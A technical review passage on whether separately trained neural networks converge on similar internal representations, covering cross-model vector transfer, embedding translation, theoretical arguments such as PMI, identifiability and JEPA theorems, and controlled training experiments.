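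The study then injected the converted vectors into the receiving model while it generated text, and checked whether the model's vector for that text was closest to its vector for the original question. This succeeded in 23.3% of trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, compared with none when the injected vector came from a different question. It never succeeded in the two pairs where Mistral-7B was the receiving model. Even in successful trials, the text could be only loosely related to the question. For example, a question about how many wheels a bicycle has led to text about how many legs animals have.

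The one positive result, 7 successes in 30 trials, is fragile. The trials were 10 questions run three times each, so as few as three questions could account for all 7 successes. The statistical test treats the trials as independent, and even so the corrected p-value is 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The evidence that architecture caused the failures is also weak. The three pairs tested during text generation all have the same broad design, and FLAN-T5, the one model with a different design, was not among them. The paper lists other possible causes, including model size, the choice of layer and the compression of two of the models to 4-bit numbers. Cheng and colleagues did get keys from a Llama model to work in a Mistral-7B model, with 34% success. That was the lowest rate among their 20 pairs, but Mistral's own keys succeeded only 44% of the time, which was also the lowest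 rate for any model's own keys. Relative to that maximum, the Llama keys did about as well as donor keys in other pairs. The August failures therefore probably have more to do with how the study converted and inserted the vectors than with Mistral's architecture. They do show that a swap can fail to change the output as intended even when the two models' vectors match well.

### Translation without matched examples

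Every map so far depended on matched examples, which are inputs that both models processed. If two representations have the same internal relations, those relations alone should be enough to work out the correspondence. Finding it this way is a stricter test than ordinary stitching. Clusters of random noise would fail, because nothing in the noise indicates which cluster goes with which class.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders, models that turn a whole passage into one vector for use in search. Their method, vec2vec, receives one collection of vectors from each encoder, and the two collections come from different texts. It trains a translator to meet several conditions:

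- A second network, trained to spot translated vectors, cannot tell them from real ones.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back returns it to where it started.
- The inner products between vectors stay the same after translation.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per encoder and kept the best of several runs, because the training is unstable. To test a translator, they translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other encoder's space belonged to the same passage. Across the 20 ordered pairs of five encoders, it did for 82–100% of passages, depending on the pair.

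Six of those pairs are weak evidence because they join three encoders all built on the same language model, BERT, and their vectors matched correctly at least 99% of the time without translation. The other 14 pairs provide a better test. Their vectors matched no better than chance before translation, and they also reached 82–100% accuracy after it.

The test conditions were still favourable, because all the training passages and the main test passages came from a single collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. Translation from the encoder GTR to the encoder E5 found the right match for 84% of the main test passages but only 1% of patient records, and translation from GTR to Granite fell from 99% to 51%. The encoders may represent medical text differently, or the translator may not have learned that part of the space. The average cosine similarity between GTR's translated vectors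 and E5's real ones barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, so the failure would not have been visible from that measure alone.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match images with text in the same blind way. They looked for the pairing that makes the distances among the images agree best with the distances among the texts. Ten images and ten texts can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and the number grows extremely fast as items are added. On four datasets, many of the matching problems had a solution well above chance, and the researchers built an image classifier that used no labelled pictures. But they also developed a way to select problems in which a match was likely, so the result shows only that some sets of images and texts share enough structure to be matched blindly.

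### What swaps can reveal about blind spots

A shared code for known facts does not show whether two models represent their mistakes in the same way. Suppose a donor model in *Plato's Key* wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. If its key for "Australia" were moved into a recipient that has learned the right answer, it would presumably still retrieve "Canberra", because in this design the key identifies the country and the recipient's weights supply the city. Two models with interchangeable keys could therefore make the same mistakes or completely different ones.

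To test this, researchers could fit a map on facts that both models get right, then apply it to facts that the donor gets wrong and check whether the recipient gives the same wrong answers. They would have to move a vector taken after the donor has retrieved its answer. No published study appears to have done this, or to have used a fitted map to move an existing bias from one model to another. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) passes biases between models, but through training data.

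The closest experiments use steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its output in a chosen way. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used a linear map to convert a steering vector for dogs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the converted vector made a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write about dogs. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors that change the language of the reply between two Gemma models, which worked well for some languages and badly for others.

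A bias might transfer in the same way. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a converted direction can work only to the extent that both models encode the concept along directions that the map matches up. But a successful transfer would show only that the second model can express the bias when someone adds it, not that the model already had the bias.

Invariance-aware stitching comes closer to measuring shared blind spots because it depends on what a network ignores. If network A represents a cat and a patch of adjusted pixels identically, its later layers cannot tell them apart, and the test measures whether network B also treats them alike. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that, among the image classifiers they tested, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures were more alike in what they ignored than ordinary networks were.

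## Theories of why representations converge

A theory of convergence has to explain both why separately trained networks converge and what they converge on. Some proposed causes would lead networks towards an accurate model of the world, but others would lead them just as reliably to the same mistake if it fits the training data.

### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures, each of which narrows the range of representations that training can produce.

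The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell day from night can use almost any representation that includes brightness. If it also has to name animals, read signs and judge distances, it has far fewer options. Each training example adds a constraint, and predicting the next word of web text amounts to many tasks because the text covers so many subjects.

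According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to learn similar representations. If a best representation exists for some objective, small networks may be unable to compute it and may learn different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best one, even if their architectures differ. This requires enough data, and it applies to networks with different objectives only if those objectives have similar optima.

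The simplicity bias hypothesis is that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and that this tendency grows with network size. Such a bias would discourage very large networks from each fitting the data in a needlessly complicated way of their own, which the two preceding theories don't rule out. Part of the bias comes from penalties that developers add to training, for instance on large weights, but it also appears without them.

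All three pressures can produce shared mistakes. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, networks can learn to identify wolves by the snow. More tasks would rule out this rule only if at least one of them included a wolf without snow or snow without a wolf, so no number of tasks based on the same photographs would help. Greater capacity brings a network closer to the best representation for its training data, so if relying on snow gives the lowest training error, larger networks will rely on it more consistently.

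Simplicity bias is the most worrying of the three because it favors the simplest of the rules that fit the data equally well, and that rule may be wrong. In the CoinRun game, "run to the end of the level" is plausibly a simpler rule than "find the coin", and both earned full reward in training. Separately trained agents would then tend to learn the same wrong rule, and larger agents would do so more often if the bias grows with size.

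Huh and colleagues expect more data to solve much of this, because a model with a low error on the whole internet and all scientific measurements should also have a low error on reality. That holds for mistakes that some of the data contradicts, but not for mistakes repeated throughout the data. They partly accept this point, since they expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but still reproduce them, and more accurately. They cite earlier research as evidence for the three pressures but do not test them separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

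### Why co-occurrence leads to one table

The pressures don't specify which representation networks converge on. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate for contrastive learners, which are networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that belong together from random pairs. SimCLR for images and SimCSE for sentences are well-known examples. The derivation runs as follows:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. P(a, b) is the probability of finding events a and b close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each event on its own.
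2. In training, the learner receives pairs of two kinds. Positive pairs occur with probability P(a, b). Negative pairs consist of two independently chosen events, so they occur with probability P(a)P(b).
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is positive are P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)), multiplied by a constant that depends only on the mix of positive and negative pairs.
4. The learner expresses its estimate of the log odds as the inner product of its two vectors. With unlimited data and perfect training, it reaches

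⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

5. A real learner receives observations instead of events. Suppose that a camera turns every event into exactly one image and never turns two events into the same image. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their events, so the images have the same PMI table as the events.
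6. If every event also has exactly one sentence of its own, the sentences have that table too. A vision learner and a language learner therefore end up with the same table of inner products, apart from the constants.

The constants do not affect distances. The squared distance between two items is K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b), and adding the same number to every cell leaves it unchanged. The two learners therefore agree on all distances, which is the strongest criterion of similarity. Inner products cannot reproduce every possible table, so the proof also assumes the world is smooth enough for them to reproduce this one.

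The representation a network learns depends on its training objective as well as on the world. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves for a small, finite model that two learners with different contrastive objectives will, with enough data, agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves, because they learn the same relation but pass it through different increasing functions. Several of the paper's predictions failed for trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions, and image and text models differ even in the order of distances.

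Huh and colleagues note that an event in the derivation can be any variable that indexes the observations, physical or not. The proof therefore guarantees agreement on the statistics of whatever was recorded, which may differ from the statistics of the world.

### The colour study

Huh and colleagues illustrate the derivation with colours. Abdou and others found in 2021 that the distances between colour words in language models' representations are close to the distances people perceive between the colours, and that the match improves as the models get larger. Huh and colleagues reproduced this result with a contrastive and a predictive language model. They then built a second representation from pictures alone, using the PMI of colours that occur together in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The language and picture representations both had roughly the same layout of colours as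 CIELAB, a standard colour space whose distances approximate perceived differences.

The study shows that co-occurrence in two very different kinds of data can lead to similar arrangements of colours. But colour is an unusually easy case, because three numbers are enough to specify a colour. Human perception also shaped both the pictures and the words, since people design cameras around human vision and name colours by how they look. The match could therefore come partly from perception, and not only from how colours occur in the world.

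### When observations lose information

The derivation fails at step 5 if several events produce the same observation. Suppose red and green apples are equally common, but red apples appear with autumn leaves three times as often as they would by chance, and green apples only as often as they would by chance. A vision learner can represent the two kinds separately, with PMIs of ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1 = 0. If the captions contain only the word "apple", a language learner has a single PMI, the log of the average ratio (ln 2 = 0.69), and no rotation can recover the two separate values from it.

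This kind of information loss would explain why longer captions increased similarity in Huh and colleagues' experiment. They also expect network capacity to limit similarity.

### When every record has the same distortion

Observations can also preserve every detail and still be an unrepresentative sample. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 70% of the world's bananas are yellow and the rest are green or brown, but that people mostly photograph and describe ripe ones, so 95% of the bananas in both photographs and captions are yellow. In the world and in the records alike, 20% of all objects are yellow. The PMI of "banana" and "yellow" is then the logarithm of the share of bananas that are yellow divided by the share of all objects that are yellow:

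| | World | Photographs and captions |
|---|---|---|
| PMI of banana and yellow | ln(0.70/0.20) = ln 3.5 = 1.25 | ln(0.95/0.20) = ln 4.75 = 1.56 |
| PMI of banana and not yellow | ln(0.30/0.80) = −0.98 | ln(0.05/0.80) = −2.77 |

A vision learner and a language learner would both converge on 1.56 instead of 1.25, so they would agree perfectly but make the same error. The error is much larger for the bananas missing from the records. Both learners would treat a banana that isn't yellow as six times rarer than it is, and a test made from the same photographs or captions would not reveal this.

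If the photographs had this distortion but the captions did not, the vision learner would converge on 1.56 and the language learner on 1.25. Comparing the two models would show that at least one was wrong, but not which one. Real captions may well be distorted in the opposite direction, since people are more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow.

Similarity between the representations of an image model and a text model is some evidence against errors that come from only one kind of data, but not against errors that come from what people choose to record. Two language models trained on the same web pages can share both kinds of error. Experiments that change the training data of only one network could measure how often this happens.

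### What identical predictions imply

The PMI derivation covers contrastive learners, but most language models predict the next word. Identifiability theory, which concerns how far a model's outputs determine its internal representation, applies to them more directly. Roeder and others proved a central identifiability theorem in 2021, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates it and tests its limits.

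The theorem concerns models that compute the probability of an output y, such as a next word or a class label, from an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the representation of the input in the last layer, g(y) is a vector for each possible output, and the sum runs over all outputs y′. GPT-style language models and ordinary image classifiers have this form. Choose one output y₀ for comparison. The sum then cancels:

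log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models assign the same probability to every output for every input, the right-hand side must also be the same in both. Each output y gives one linear equation that connects the two representations of x. If the representations have M dimensions and M of these equations are independent, they can be solved to give

f(x) = A f′(x)

where A is one fixed, invertible matrix for all inputs. The theorem therefore requires a diversity condition, which is that the vectors for inputs and outputs spread over all M dimensions. GPT-2 should meet it easily, because it has about 50,000 possible outputs and only a few thousand dimensions at most.

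This conclusion is weaker than the platonic hypothesis in one respect, because the matrix A can stretch the space as well as rotate it. Two models with identical outputs could therefore still have a low CKA or mKNN. The theorem also doesn't show that the shared predictions are right, since two models with identical outputs make identical errors.

Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations. They start with a classifier that represents inputs in one cluster per class, each close to the output vector of its class. A second classifier has the same clusters and output vectors but assigns them to the classes in a different order, so cats might lie next to dogs in the first classifier and next to trucks in the second. In both, every input still lies closest to the right output vector.

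As the output vectors get longer, both classifiers become almost certain of the right answer, and the difference between their probabilities approaches zero. But the clusters stay where they were, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Two models can therefore come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on the training data and still have very different representations.

Nielsen and colleagues found the same thing in practice when they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. Some performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. They also defined a stricter distance between models, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and proved that models close by this measure must have similar representations. Logarithms preserve differences between very small probabilities, such as those a model gives to "dog" and "truck" for a picture of a cat. In experiments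 on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and also had more similar representations, as the capacity hypothesis predicts.

The construction depends on models that are nearly certain of their predictions. It probably applies less to language models than to classifiers, because language models often spread their probability over several plausible next words. But it rules out the general argument that good models must have similar representations because they give the same answers. If good classifiers do have similar representations, something in their training or architecture must favour one arrangement over others that would also work.

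### A theorem for networks that compare two views

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, claimed in October to have turned the hypothesis into a theorem. It applies to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA receives pairs of related inputs and learns to give both members of a pair nearly the same vector. An additional term in its objective prevents collapse, in which every input would get the same vector. The proof itself is short:

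1. The world has a finite number of states. Each kind of data turns every state into its own distinct observation, so any network that reads photographs is also a function of the states.
2. Training pairs link some states to others. Suppose that the pairs of photographs and the pairs of captions link the same states equally often.
3. Written in terms of states, the two networks then have exactly the same training objective.
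4. If that objective has only one best solution apart from rotations, both networks will reach it when training succeeds, and a single rotation will convert one representation into the other.

The last condition, that the solution is unique, matters most. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for JEPAs whose k dimensions must be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Such a network learns the k patterns of variation that the training pairs preserve best. The solution is unique if the pairs preserve the k-th pattern strictly better than the next one, a difference called a spectral gap. If the two patterns are tied, different networks may learn different ones.

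In practice, the theory emphasizes the choice of pairs. Balestriero and LeCun call two separate observations of one scene, such as two people's captions for a photograph, good views. Two altered copies of one observation, such as the same caption with different words hidden, are bad views. Altered copies share accidental details such as wording, and a network may use some of its dimensions to represent them. No rotation can match those dimensions to anything in a network that processes photographs. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-word prediction has a similar fault, because the beginning and the continuation of a document share its author's style.

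To test this, they trained text networks of the same size on captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each, and compared them with DINOv2. The network with good views reached an mKNN of 0.232, versus 0.132 for the one with bad views and 0.122 for next-word prediction. Next-word prediction on two joined captions of the same picture reached only 0.132, so most of the gain came from the objective, not the extra caption.

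### The 42-fold comparison

In a larger experiment in the paper, a text network with 109 million parameters learned from the texts of web images. With good views, it reached an mKNN of 0.109 with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures after 21.6 million training samples. A network of the same size trained on next-word prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million samples, about 42 times as many. After 900 million samples, the network with good views reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger.

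The factor of 42 may be too high. Balestriero and LeCun scored the next-word network only at the end of its training, so it may have reached 0.11 well before then. Each sample with good views also contains three texts, so the factor falls to 14 when measured by the amount of text read. A comparison at equal numbers of samples is more reliable. After 21.6 million samples, a smaller text network scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-word prediction.

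Balestriero and LeCun also fitted a scaling law to the share of pictures whose nearest caption, after a rotation, was the right one. This share rose with the logarithm of the number of samples, and faster when more of the training pairs were good views. The law predicted 85 new runs with a typical error of 0.0093, about the same as the difference between two runs when only the random seed changed. At 320 million samples, beyond the range of the fit, it predicted a share of 0.455 for training with good views only, but the actual share was 0.418.

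A more serious problem is that an AI captioner wrote two of the three texts for each web image. The captioner's vision component was CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, so some of the similarity between the text network and DINOv2 may have come through CLIP. When the researchers used only the original caption and a paraphrase written without access to the image, mKNN fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The captioner doesn't explain why good views did better than the other two objectives, since all three used the same texts, but it does weaken the comparison with ordinary language models.

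The theorem also supports the shared-structure explanation less than its title suggests. Its second step requires the training pairs for both kinds of data to link the same states, and people decide which observations count as a pair. If they grouped photographs and captions by the same mistaken categories, the theorem would guarantee that both networks learned the mistake. In an experiment with video, the choice of pairs affected how similar the networks were. DINOv2, whose own pairs are crops of one photograph, was more similar to an image network trained on crops of single frames (0.144) than to one trained on different frames of a video (0.132).

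### Objections to the theorem

Two replies appeared in November. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out a tension between the theorem and its motivating example. If both members of a pair show the same scene, and each observation fully determines the state of the world, then every pair links a state only to itself. The objective is then zero for any representation that depends only on the state and meets the variance conditions.

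Suppose the world contains only a dog, a wolf and a car, and each network represents them in one dimension. One network could put the car at one end and both animals at the other, while another could put the dog and the wolf at opposite ends with the car in the middle. Both solutions are perfect, but no rotation turns one into the other. With 60 states and eight dimensions, the perfect solutions form a 436-dimensional space, and the rotations of any one solution account for only 28 of those dimensions.

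The formal version of the theorem avoids this problem because it allows pairs to link different but related states. Li accepts that the theorem may hold in that case, but objects that the experiments do not establish the unique solution it needs. Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly, partly because a caption describes only part of a picture. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of training pairs affects similarity, but they do not test the theorem.

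*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) examines the anti-collapse term used in the experiments, which pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution. The paper that presented the theorem had assumed, without proof, that this version has a unique solution. Xu's simplest counterexample has two scenes with two possible observations each. A network that represents only the scene produces two distinct values, which fit a Gaussian badly. If it also distinguishes the observations within a scene, it produces four values, and the better fit outweighs the penalty for separating them. Every optimal network therefore keeps some accidental detail, and the optimal solutions are not all rotations of one another. In a larger example with 512 dimensions, the proof guarantees only a small amount of this detail, just over 0.015% of the variation. The counterexamples refute the general guarantee, but they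 don't show that real networks keep much of this detail.

Xu also shows that greater similarity can come with worse predictions. In a toy task, the next word depended on both the scene and a detail of the observation. A JEPA represented the scene more accurately than a next-word predictor did, but its prediction loss was 0.674, while the next-word predictor's was 0.387. Predicting text well may require details of wording that a vision model cannot share. This limits the capacity hypothesis, since keeping those details would improve a language model's predictions.

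### Natural abstractions and minimal world models

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a broader reason to expect convergence, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have no effect on anything far away. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a gas soon stop mattering, while its temperature and pressure continue to affect its surroundings. Any system that must predict the world with limited resources should therefore learn much the same summaries, and everyday concepts such as "tree" may be such summaries.

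On this view, networks should agree more on broad concepts than on details. Koepke and colleagues found roughly this pattern in image and text models, although shared training data could also produce it. The hypothesis concerns which concepts a system uses, not whether what it has learned about them is true. For example, two networks could both have the concept of a wolf and both wrongly predict snow around it.

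*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies a related question mathematically. A transducer is a simple world model with hidden states, which takes an action, produces an observation and moves to a new state. One example alternates between 0 and 1, and pauses when the action is "stay". It needs only two states. A four-state version behaves identically, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state version. If every world model with the same behaviour could be reduced to one minimal model in this way, that model would be a natural candidate for what different networks have in common.

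In unrestricted transducers, some behaviours have several implementations with very different structures, even when the comparison allows for small errors. Similar behaviour does imply similar structure for two restricted kinds: linear transducers, whose states are vectors, and predictive transducers, in which the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. Cifuentes proves that for linear transducers, a small difference in behaviour leads to only a proportionally small difference between the minimal models, provided that the behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions. A similar result holds for predictive transducers under further assumptions.

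This matters because separately trained networks learn from slightly different data and never behave identically. But the results apply to real networks only if training produces minimal models of these kinds. Earlier experiments found signs of minimal predictive models inside neural networks, but no one has yet found minimal linear ones. The proofs apply whether or not the behaviour is accurate, so two networks trained on slightly different versions of the same distorted record would have similar minimal models too.

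### Convergent realism and the problem of content

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories get closer to the truth over time. Its defenders argue that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least approximately true. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if networks could describe pictures, translate languages and solve problems without having learned a good deal about how the world works.

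The best-known objection, made by the philosopher Larry Laudan in 1981, is that many successful theories turned out to be wrong, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. Scientists gave up some of these theories after experiments designed to test them against rivals. A network that learns from a fixed collection of text or pictures cannot run such experiments, so the analogy supports convergence on the truth only where the training data already contain cases that distinguish true regularities from false ones.

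*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a different objection, that similarity between two networks does not settle what their representations are about. It draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in poor light. The state might represent "dog" and misrepresent the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and be accurate both times. Its correlations with the world are the same in either case. Two networks with identical tables of similarities would have identical correlations, so the tables cannot show which reading is correct either.

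According to teleosemantics, an influential theory of representation, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In the classical version of the theory, this function comes from evolution, but neural networks have no evolutionary history. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, learning can also give a state its function, if the state plays a stable part in the system's success. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore recommends studying how later parts of a network use a state and how this use contributes to success or failure at a task.

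The objection is strong against inferring claims about reality directly from similarity. The paper is less convincing when it treats the inflated scores that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical case of the disjunction problem. Null calibration removes similarity due to chance, but it cannot determine whether two networks represent wolves or snow. Learned functions may not settle this either. If every wolf in training stood in snow, a state that indicated wolves would have contributed as much to the network's success as one that indicated snow. The two would differ only when the network received a wolf without snow.

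## Training experiments that vary one cause at a time

Researchers can study what makes networks' representations similar by training networks while changing only one factor, then measuring how much the similarity changes. The factor can be the random seed, the data, the objective, the architecture or the starting weights. These experiments separate the shared-structure explanation from the shared-training explanation more directly than a survey of existing models can.

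Training with a different random seed changes a network somewhat, so an effect of data or architecture is convincing only if it is larger than the effect of the seed. Checking this requires several training runs per condition, which takes a lot of compute for large networks, and few studies do it.

### The seed

Networks that differ only in their random seed usually learn very similar representations. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) cites earlier experiments in which this similarity increased with network width.

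But the data alone do not always determine what two runs have in common. A linear autoencoder, one of the simplest networks, compresses an input x into a shorter vector Ex and reconstructs the input as DEx, where E and D are tables of weights. For any invertible matrix M,

DEx = (DM⁻¹)(ME)x

A second network with the representation MEx therefore gives exactly the same outputs. But M can stretch the space, so the distances between inputs can differ between two equally good networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that the training procedure determines M, and so determines whether distances match across runs.

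A penalty on large weights is a simple example. Stretching the representation makes the weights in E larger and those in D smaller. If training minimises the sum of all squared weights along with the error, the best balance between E and D determines the representation except for rotations and reflections. Separate runs then produce the same distances between represented points, even though accurate reconstruction doesn't require this.

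### The data

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of DINOv3, a model that learns from unlabelled images. Each version had 300 million parameters and was trained with the same recipe on 10 million images. One learned from web photographs, another from satellite images and the third from microscope images of cells.

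The researchers compared each network with human brains instead of with the other networks. They used the usual linear map to predict brain activity from a network's vectors, using recordings of people looking at photographs, and scored each network by the correlation between predicted and actual activity for new pictures. Training raised this score for all three networks. The one trained on web photographs ended with a significantly higher score and led in most of the brain areas examined.

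Both explanations can account for part of this result. Satellite and cell images contain edges and textures, as photographs do, and Raugel and colleagues think these shared features are enough for a partial match with early visual areas. The remaining gap shows that the choice of training images also matters.

Resemblance to the brain is weak evidence that the three networks resemble each other. The study reports average scores of only about 0.1 for its trained networks, and two quantities that each correlate at 0.1 with a third can correlate with each other anywhere from −0.98 to 1. The study also trained only one network for each kind of image, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

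Raugel and colleagues also varied network size and training length. Four networks with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, all trained on 1.7 billion photographs, scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107 in order of size. A 50-fold increase in size raised the score by about 11%. Training had a much larger effect, raising the score of a network with 7 billion parameters from 0.03 to 0.09. The score had reached half its final value after about 2% of the training.

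### The objective

Ciernik and colleagues tested whether models that are similar on one image dataset are also similar on another. They used 64 existing vision models instead of training new ones, and grouped them by objective, data, architecture and size. They computed the CKA of every pair of models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated these scores between datasets, two at a time. A high correlation means that model pairs that are more similar on one dataset also tend to be more similar on the other.

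Similarity between models carried over fairly well from one dataset to another, with an average correlation of 0.756. It carried over less well to specialised pictures, such as aircraft or medical images, so a similarity score from everyday photographs is a poor predictor of whether two models will represent X-rays similarly.

The training objective made the largest difference, while architecture and size mattered less. Similarities carried over best among the 20 models that had learned without labels or captions, and worst between the 14 trained with captions and the 30 trained to classify. The pattern remained in a set of six models chosen to combine two architectures with the three kinds of objective.

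The study measured how consistent similarities are, not how high they are. The models trained with captions were the most alike on individual datasets. The effect of the objective was also hard to separate from that of the data, because only the models trained with captions had learned from the largest web collections, and none of them had learned from ImageNet. The researchers cite Conwell and others, who found that training data may matter more for similarity than architecture or objective.

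A smaller comparison changed only the training data. Each of four architectures had one version trained on ImageNet and another on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities carried over better among the four scene networks. The multitask hypothesis would suggest the opposite, because ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes should leave fewer workable representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that narrow training restricts the solutions more, while varied photographs offer more shortcuts. But four networks make only six pairs, so this is weak evidence.

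The study also found that many pairs of models did well on ImageNet with quite different representations. On narrower datasets, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. A photograph of an animal in its habitat contains many clues, so one model can rely on the animal and another on the background. This suggests that good models need not all rely on background cues, such as snow behind a wolf.

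### Architecture and world models

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, built world models from two parts. A vision network with frozen weights turned camera images into vectors, and a six-layer predictor learned to compute the next image's vectors from the previous ones and the action. They paired the same predictor design with DINOv2, SigLIP (trained with captions), MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and ResNet (an older, convolutional design). They trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or handling a rope.

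Each predictor was compared, using mKNN, with a reference predictor that used the smallest DINOv2. In most tasks, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to the reference over ten rounds of training. After the first round, the predictors were usually less alike than their vision networks, and their similarity often rose afterwards, so they did not simply inherit it from those networks. Training for up to 50 rounds brought no steady further increase.

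The ResNet predictor remained much less similar to the others, which the researchers attribute to its vision network's architecture. But it also planned poorly, succeeding in 30% of trials on a navigation task with a wall and 26% on a pushing task, while the reference succeeded in 90% on both. Under the platonic hypothesis, weak models should differ from strong ones, so its low similarity may come from weaker capability instead. Researchers would need a convolutional network that plans as well as the reference to separate these explanations.

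Li, Ma and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. In the maze, every combination succeeded at least 72% of the time. On the harder wall task, DINOv2 layers followed by SigLIP layers succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 90% and 86% for the intact models. DINOv2 followed by MAE succeeded in 42%, but MAE followed by DINOv2 succeeded in only 2%. Success on an easy task can hide serious differences between predictors. Because all the predictors learned from the same simulated environments, the study cannot separate the effect of a shared world from that of shared data.

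### Worlds with a known structure

In a synthetic world, researchers know exactly how much two kinds of data have in common. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, constructed pairs of inputs of the form

x₁ = (r, u₁) and x₂ = φ(r, u₂)

Here r is information that both inputs contain, while u₁ and u₂ are each unique to one input. The function φ scrambles the second input without losing any information, so that the two kinds of data look different, as pictures and text do. Each pair has a label that depends on a fixed number of features. The researchers varied how many of these features were unique to one input, trained one network on each kind of input to predict the label, and measured the CKA between the two networks.

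When all the relevant information was shared, deeper networks could undo the scrambling, and the two representations became more alike. As the number of unique features rose, the highest CKA between any two networks fell, and extra depth no longer reliably increased similarity. Accuracy still improved with depth, but with more than three unique features, the more accurate networks were in some cases less similar.

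This supports the suggestion by Huh and colleagues that shared information limits similarity. But both networks learned to predict the same label, which alone encourages them to group the inputs in the same way, so the result does not show that a shared world is enough to produce similarity.

Results on real data were comparable. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues took the Wikipedia pictures and captions from the 2024 paper, replaced pixels in the pictures with noise, and deleted random characters from the captions. The highest similarity between language models and DINOv2 fell as they damaged more of the data. With a quarter of the data damaged, better language models were no longer more similar to DINOv2.

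They also trained networks on several multimodal datasets. For written and spoken digits, which carry the same information, similarity and accuracy were correlated at 0.94 and 0.97. For emotions in videos, all six correlations for vision, sound and text were negative, from −0.15 to −0.37. A speaker's words, face and voice can carry different clues, and a network that kept only what they have in common would lose some of those clues.

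### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, kept the output and the architecture fixed and changed how they obtained the weights. They started with a network from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program produced altered copies of the networks behind them, sometimes with extra neurons. One line of networks led to a picture of a skull.

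The researchers rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks produced practically identical pictures.

The only input is the pixel's position, so the researchers could display each neuron's activity over all inputs as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves were not symmetric until the final layer, and most neurons showed irregular patches. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the skull.

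Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured, because the network computes a single regularity such as symmetry in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent change together. The difference between the two kinds of representation remained when they viewed the network along other axes, used a more common type of neuron, or repeated the experiment with two other pictures.

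Two networks can therefore behave alike on every possible input and still work very differently inside. How far this applies to large models is much less certain. The experiment compared a bred network with a trained one, and two trained networks could both be fractured in similar ways. Each network also had a single narrow task, drawing one skull, and the multitask hypothesis predicts that such a task has many solutions.

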